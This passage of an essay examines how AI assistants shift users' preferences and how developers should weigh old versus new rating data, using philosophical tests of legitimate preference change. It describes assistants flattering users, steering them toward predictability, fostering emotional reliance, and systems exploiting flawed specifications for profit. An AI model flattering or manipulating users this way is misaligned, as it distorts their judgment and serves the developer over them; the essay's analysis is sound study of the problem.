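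An anchor would now hold the students partly to the editors' tastes. The students could complain that the editors have too much influence, but not that the developer has overruled their change of mind, because they haven't changed their minds. Without the anchor, the editors could complain that the assistant no longer serves them. This is a dispute about fairness between groups. To resolve it, the developer would have to decide how much weight each group deserves or give the groups different answers, and weighting records by age is a poor substitute for doing either.

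Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem in their framework. If training mixes judgments from different people and times without keeping track of them, the result resembles a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose and that may match no real person's preferences. They think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance. Discarding old records doesn't solve this problem, because new data also come from a mixture of people.

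Other people's past wishes can still be a reason to act. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Roshni's late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. Pettigrew thinks Roshni may reasonably let that wish decide a close choice. Users also benefit from the work of earlier raters, but most of those raters were doing a paid job or clicking a button, and few would have had any wish about how the assistant should treat later users. They are useful mainly as a comparison group, if they made their judgments before the assistant could influence them, but that doesn't give their preferences authority over anyone else's.

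### Individual settings and consent

Developers could avoid much of this by letting people choose. Each user could select encouraging or blunt feedback, or ask the assistant to keep to the preferences they expressed in January. Keeping to earlier preferences isn't paternalistic when the user has asked for it. The *PRISM-X* follow-up suggests that records of a person's preferences may also remain useful for a long time.

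But people can withdraw their consent. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or let her earlier request achieve nothing. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise about autonomy.

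One compromise would be to let Alice cancel the instruction with a day's notice, which would protect her from a passing craving without binding her for long. But it would do little about a preference that had shifted over several months, because she would still want to cancel the next day. Any anchor that people can switch off would protect them less the more their preferences had shifted, because they would have more reason to switch it off.

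Many people would never open the settings. Many workers don't sign up for retirement plans on their own, so employers have raised savings rates by enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. The developer's default would similarly determine how the assistant treats most users. An anchored default that users can easily change would be a nudge, but it would still be mildly paternalistic if the developer chose it for users' own good.

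Users would also need to understand what they were choosing. "A weight of 0.25 on older data" means little to most people. Two sample comments on their own cover letter would show them the difference. The developer would have to keep these choices out of the preference data. If it treated each switch to encouraging feedback as evidence for a more encouraging default, an AI-induced shift could enter the next model through the settings.

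## Which preference changes should count as legitimate

Whatever default a developer chooses, the assistant will follow some changes in people's preferences and resist others. Weighting judgments by age can't show which changes the assistant should follow, because it responds to how far preferences have moved, not why. Suppose that over a year the share of raters who pick answers with sources rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the share who pick praise for a cover letter rises by the same amount. Any age-based weighting would treat both changes alike, even if raters learned to value sources by catching errors and learned to like praise by getting a lot of it.

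A developer who refuses to examine why preferences changed still implicitly decides which changes are legitimate, meaning which ones deserve to shape the next model. Following the newest judgments means accepting every change as legitimate, while keeping a permanent anchor to older judgments means treating every change as partly suspect.

Legitimacy in this sense depends mostly on how a preference changed, and much less on whether the new preference is good. This makes it easier to agree on which changes are legitimate. For example, people who disagree about the value of praise can still agree that it would be wrong to drug someone into wanting it.

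Preference changes are easy to accept when they happen because people have learned something. For these cases, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system could aim at what people would want if they were better informed. The researchers find it harder to say what a system should do about changes that leave people no better informed, such as slow drift or adaptation to an addictive environment.

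### Four invented cases

Suppose three groups of raters have used the same assistant for months. The first now prefers answers with sources, because its members followed the links, found a few wrong claims and began to distrust answers without links. The second now prefers flattering answers, and most of its members take the praise as an honest assessment. The third has grown used to the assistant's phrasing, such as restating the question at the start of every reply, and picks answers with that phrasing without noticing.

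The last group now turns to AI rather than friends for emotional support, a shift that also appeared in the 28-day study with OpenAI. This shift would enter preference data when raters pick a reply that keeps comforting them over one that suggests calling a friend.

Assume that none of these changes would have happened without the assistant, and that everyone involved is happy with what they now prefer.

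### Whether the person could steer the change

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann (2023) counts a change as illegitimate if something seriously impeded the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. For example, two people might both come to prefer blunt criticism. One asks for it, finds it unpleasant, eases off for a while and tries again. The other has an assistant that gradually becomes blunter without saying so. Only the first person could have slowed or reversed the change.

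Ammann worries that assistants will steer people, in the earlier sense of making them easier to predict. An assistant that guesses what someone wants to eat will guess better if that person always wants a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it leaves the person with narrower tastes and fewer chances to discover new ones.

In a comment on the essay, another researcher disputes part of this account, arguing that most recommendation systems choose the item most likely to get the next click, and that clickbait can make people less predictable later. The commenter worries more about systems trained on long-term goals, which can do better on those goals by changing their users.

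The ability to correct a change isn't much protection if the change removes the wish to correct it, and the same is true of an anchor that users can switch off. Ordinary preferences can also fail this standard, since hardly anyone steers how they come to like the food they grew up with. A change that nobody steered therefore deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily bad.

### Whether the person would disown it on learning the cause

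In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman argues that people are not autonomous with respect to a trait if they would disown it once they knew how they had acquired it. In his example, a revolutionary discovers that her devotion to her cause comes entirely from a forgotten kidnapping and torture. If that knowledge would make her reject the cause, she was never fully autonomous in her devotion to it.

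A preference change can pass the later test even if the person dislikes the process that caused it. Someone may think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them. Christman's earlier version was stricter about the process. As Mele (2020) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire failed if the person resisted its development, or would have resisted if they had paid attention to it. If a user says of a change caused by flattery, "I would have stopped this if I'd noticed, but I like it now and I'm keeping it," the change fails the earlier test but passes the later one.

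Under this standard, the fact that users can always ask for criticism doesn't settle whether a change in their preferences is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. A user who is free to ask for blunt comments may still have come to prefer praise through a process they would reject.

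The test depends only on what people would conclude if they carried out the reflection it describes, which most never do. A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hypothetical reflection seems too weak a requirement for autonomy. Actual reflection has its own problems, as Christman acknowledges. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin but on reflection tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern, although his jealousy is a more accurate guide to his feelings. Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that raters could make a similar mistake by sincerely explaining preferences they never had.

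Christman requires that nothing distort the reflection itself. His examples of what could distort it include drugs, intimidation and an education that discourages questions. An AI assistant that tells someone for months that their judgment is excellent might also distort their reflection.

### Whether the preference shrank to fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the story to argue against the idea that satisfying people's wants is enough for justice. If only the fox's wants count, excluding him from the grapes doesn't harm him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

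A developer could make the same mistake with criticism. If the assistant rarely produces a critical comment, few comparisons will include one, and users who never get useful criticism may decide they don't want it. Their preference would then be a poor reason to leave criticism out of the next model.

People often adjust their wants to their circumstances deliberately and wisely. Someone with a bad knee may give up running and learn to love swimming. Elster approves of this, which he calls character planning, but *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds that Elster distinguishes it from sour grapes in several ways that aren't equivalent. One suggestion is that sour grapes works unconsciously. But hunger and the wish for sleep also work unconsciously, and nobody thinks they threaten a person's autonomy.

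Colburn proposes a narrower test. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. The fox can't think "these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. In another example, which Colburn takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. Once people know about the frames, they must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or see the desire as an unwanted craving.

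This separates flattery from habitual phrasing better than Elster's own account does. Someone can know that they like a phrase because they have read it many times and still like it, as people do with songs from their school days. But someone who prefers the praising comment because it seems more accurate loses that reason after learning that the assistant praises nearly every letter.

### Whether it would have happened without the AI

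Another standard, from Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts objective, is that a change is legitimate only if it would have happened without the AI system. The same commenter on Ammann's essay defends this baseline because it prevents an assistant from leading people into a state that their uninfluenced selves would have hated, but concedes that it might also block beneficial changes.

Teaching shows how serious that concession is. A good writing teacher gets students to care about evidence and welcome criticism, and many of those students would never have done so alone. If the standard applied to teachers, the best ones would violate it most, and an AI tutor that taught equally well would fail for the same reason. The standard is also too lenient, since it accepts any harmful change that has some other cause.

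### Whether the person approves afterward

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they are glad they changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long held that many nudges should make people better off by their own judgment. His *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) distinguishes three situations. In the first, a nudge helps people get what they already clearly wanted. In the second, it helps them overcome a problem of self-control. In the third, the nudge itself produces the preferences by which people later judge it, or people would be content with the result of either of two nudges.

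Approval is least informative in that third situation. Suppose a developer gives one random group a flattering assistant and another a blunt one, and after six months both groups are glad of the one they got. Approval would make both changes legitimate, even though they are opposites, and the developer would have no reason to prefer one. Paul and Sunstein reach a similar conclusion in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) about life-changing decisions where people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think evidence about welfare may sometimes settle the choice.

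The more basic problem, which Pettigrew raised about the nudge to adopt a child, is that the influence may have shaped the approval too. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Her disapproval comes from the same upbringing, so it gives her no good reason to override her reluctance. Approval of flattery can be suspect for the same reason if months of flattery have also taught people that a good assistant is encouraging.

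### Changes that nobody could approve in advance

If people's approval after a change is unreliable, a developer might ask for it before the assistant has had any influence. Some worthwhile changes would fail this test too.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already accepted, and they love it. You can't compare the two lives, because no human knows what it is like to be a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm isn't much help, since they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, as is getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime of deafness. People learn what they needed to know only by making the choice, and the experience changes them.

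Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Not everyone accepts that so little can be known beforehand. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, calls the conclusion surprising, because refusing to become a vampire would seem perfectly rational.

Choosing between two comments on a cover letter is nothing like having a child, but Paul also gives a smaller example. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, can't say whether they prefer it to pineapple. Getting months of blunt criticism may be a little like tasting durian. A person who has only received encouragement can judge a single harsh comment, but not what it is like to be used to harsh comments and to write better because of them. Old preference data come from people who hadn't yet had that experience, so the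 data may be free of the assistant's influence and still reflect badly informed preferences.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) treats the lack of advance approval as a normal part of learning to value something. Callard calls it aspiration when someone tries to acquire a value that they don't yet fully have. Such a person acts on a reason that they only partly grasp and will understand properly only if they succeed. Joining a gym for one's health isn't aspiration, because the person already values health.

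Callard's argument also shows why neither early nor late approval can settle whether a preference change is legitimate. Someone who asks whether a value they already hold is worth having will judge it partly by that value, which biases the answer in its favor. If they set the value aside, they find out what a person without it should think, and they are not that person. Judgments collected after months of using an assistant have the first problem, and judgments collected before anyone used it have a version of the second.

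On Callard's account, aspiration differs from merely ending up with a new value because the person works at it, including by struggling to stay interested and trying repeatedly to get it right. Teachers and parents help with this work but can't do it for someone. This supports Ammann's emphasis on steering but removes the need for anyone to approve the resulting value first. The raters who checked sources fit this account quite well, but a learned taste for flattery doesn't, because people can acquire it without effort.

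### The verdicts

| Change | Could steer it | Would keep it on learning the cause | More than a fit to the options | Would have happened without AI | Approves afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flattering answers | No | Mostly no | Yes, if criticism was on offer | No | Yes |
| Habitual phrasing | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI over friends for support | Partly | Depends on the person | Depends on whether friends were available | No | Yes |

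Each of the last two columns has the same entry in every row. The cases were set up that way, but many real AI-induced shifts would have the same combination of entries, because people tend to be content with what they have come to like. A developer relying on the no-AI standard alone would hold back both the taste for sources and the taste for flattery, and one relying on later approval would follow both. Unfortunately, these are also the two standards that developers could most easily measure, the first with a comparison group and the second with a survey question. The standards that do separate the cases require knowing how people's preferences changed, and preference records almost never contain that information.

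Whether a growing preference for sources is legitimate depends on whether the raters opened the links. If they had only come to like how links look, and trusted answers more for having them, the change would resemble a growing preference for flattery, but the choices in the data would be identical. A developer therefore can't draw up a permanent list of legitimate traits, because the same trait can gain favor for good reasons in one population and poor reasons in another.

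The standards disagree most sharply about raters' growing taste for the assistant's habitual phrasing. Nobody steered the change, but hardly anyone would mind on learning about it. It is unclear whether the raters' taste narrowed to fit the options. The assistant offered only one style and they came to like it, but none of them had wanted another style and given up on it. The question is trivial for a single user, but it matters more if hundreds of millions of people come to expect the same phrasing, which is the sort of narrowing that worries Ammann.

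Whether a preference for emotional support from a chatbot counts as legitimate depends on how the person came to it. One person may have had friends who mocked them, and found that a chatbot helped them say things they had never said aloud. Another may have lost touch with everyone and decided that friends were never much use, which is close to sour grapes. The preference may also become harder to reverse with time, because friendships neglected for a year may be lost, whereas someone tired of flattery can switch it off as easily after a year as after a week.

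### Limits on how far an assistant may change people

Developers could limit in advance how an assistant may influence people, instead of sorting preference changes after they happen. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that an AI system should pursue people's well-being only within such limits. It treats preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and describes five constraints.

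Inner coherence limits lasting conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as wanting praise now while wanting to become a better writer. Reflective endorsement requires that when people look back at the end of a period, they wouldn't much prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. Epistemic integrity requires that the factual errors behind people's preferences not grow on average, but it doesn't cover moral disagreements. Under the empowerment constraint, a system that is unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open.

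The constraint closest to the problem of old data is bounded influence. It compares people's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

gap at time t = distance between average preferences with the assistant and average preferences under the baseline

The sum of the gaps over a period must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum. The baseline can be something other than the absence of AI. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor. An AI tutor could then teach students to value evidence without using up its budget, if a human tutor would have done the same. This removes most of the objection about teaching.

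Bounded influence also has an advantage over an anchor, because it counts holding people's preferences back as influence. In the earlier run with independent drift and an anchor, the 0.63 shortfall would count against the budget as much as a push of the same size.

The runs with overshoot show where the formula needs more work. Without old data, preferences move 0.02 further from the baseline each round, and the sum of the gaps passes a budget of 10 in round 32. With an anchor of 0.25, the gap levels off at 0.40, but each further round still adds almost 0.40 to the sum, which passes 10 in round 42. If a gap lasts, its sum eventually exceeds any fixed budget, so the budget has to suit the length of the period. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. A gap of 0.3 counts the same whether it opened over one release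 or fifteen. Because the formula compares averages, it would also miss an assistant that was equally likely to move someone half a point in either direction.

The constraints work better together than alone. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, which the assistant may have influenced. Adding a limit on the gap ensures that the assistant can't have changed the person giving the endorsement very much. Flattery might satisfy both constraints and still violate epistemic integrity if it leaves people believing their letters are better than they are.

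Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their framework determines which changes are improvements. They leave open the baseline, the budget and how to measure distance, and say that these choices involve value judgments. They admit that comparing against no intervention is a poor guide when the path people are already on reflects addiction or discrimination, because protecting their agency may then require influencing them.

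### What a verdict means for the training data

If a change is clearly legitimate, as with sources, the developer should follow the new judgments. Old data would only make the assistant slower to provide something people have good reason to want.

For flattery, it would be more useful for the developer to know what people prefer once they understand what has happened than to rely on either the old judgments or the new ones. The developer could tell a group of raters that the assistant praises nine letters in ten, show them some praised letters that employers rejected, and ask them to choose again a few days later. Suppose 73 percent picked praise before and 55 percent pick it now. In Bradley–Terry scores, praise's lead has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2, and the remaining lead comes from people who want encouragement and know that they are getting it. Giving last year's evenly split judgments 78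 percent of the weight would also produce 55 percent, but the developer could not know to choose that weight without first asking informed raters.

Informing people can also influence them. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research showing that the wording of a question affects the preference people express. Raters who have just read about undeserved praise may also feel embarrassed to choose it. The developer could have two teams with opposite views on praise write separate versions of the information. If one version led to 55 percent and the other to 62 percent, the seven-point difference would show roughly how much the wording matters. Because the procedure is slow and expensive, it makes sense only for traits where held-out old comparisons have already shown a large change.

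Developers can reasonably rely on old judgments about an assistant's habitual phrasing. Raters lose little if the assistant sounds slightly less familiar, and following their new taste could spread one set of phrases further with each release. Developers could instead rewrite both answers in a plain style before raters compare them. Then neither the old taste in phrasing nor the new one would affect training, and developers wouldn't have to choose between them.

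Users should largely decide how the system handles emotional support, because the right answer differs between people and a pooled preference would suit few of them. The default still matters for everyone who never changes it. Kanwal and Tran's empowerment constraint suggests that the system should keep mentioning friends occasionally by default, because it is uncertain what a lonely person wants and a lapsed friendship is hard to recover. That may irritate some people who have thought it over and prefer AI, so they should be able to turn it off.

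### Who decides

Developers have the data and technical means to set the standard, the baseline and the budget, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Flattery and emotional reliance probably keep people using a product, and Ammann notes that firms that can steer their users benefit from steering them toward profitable behavior. A developer could count a change as legitimate whenever users approve of it afterward, a standard all four changes pass, and describe this as respect for users.

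The commenter on Ammann's essay argues that even a completely benevolent firm would struggle with this problem, because nobody knows how to specify precisely which preference changes are legitimate, and a system trained on a flawed specification may learn to exploit the flaws.

Developers could make it harder for themselves to reach convenient verdicts by publishing the standard for each trait before measuring how far preferences have moved. Outsiders could also look for a pattern across many decisions. Suppose a developer has ruled on 20 shifts, accepting nine of the ten that increase use of its product and three of the ten that reduce it. If the rulings were unrelated to the effect on use, a split at least this favorable to the developer would occur only about one time in a hundred. The pattern wouldn't prove bias, since the shifts that increased use might have been more legitimate, but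 the developer would need to explain it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards rather than leaving the choice to developers. This fits the problem well, because people expect a tutor to change what students value but don't expect a search tool to change what its users value. People might also agree on what a good tutor does even if their tastes in feedback differ. But most of the negotiators would be regular users of AI assistants, and if they had already come to like flattery, they might include it in the standards. Judgments from before assistants were common could give them evidence of what people used to choose.

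Christman's work on political legitimacy offers a reason to give raters a large say. Christman accepts that most people lack the self-knowledge that theories of autonomy seem to require, but argues that a liberal society must still treat them as the basic representatives of their own values. Applied to preference data, this would mean that experts and developers explain how a preference changed, and the people who hold it decide whether to keep it. That works for individual settings, but a shared default binds people who would have chosen differently, so that choice has to be collective. A panel of raters who have seen how their own preferences changed seems better placed to make it than a company that earns more from one of the options.
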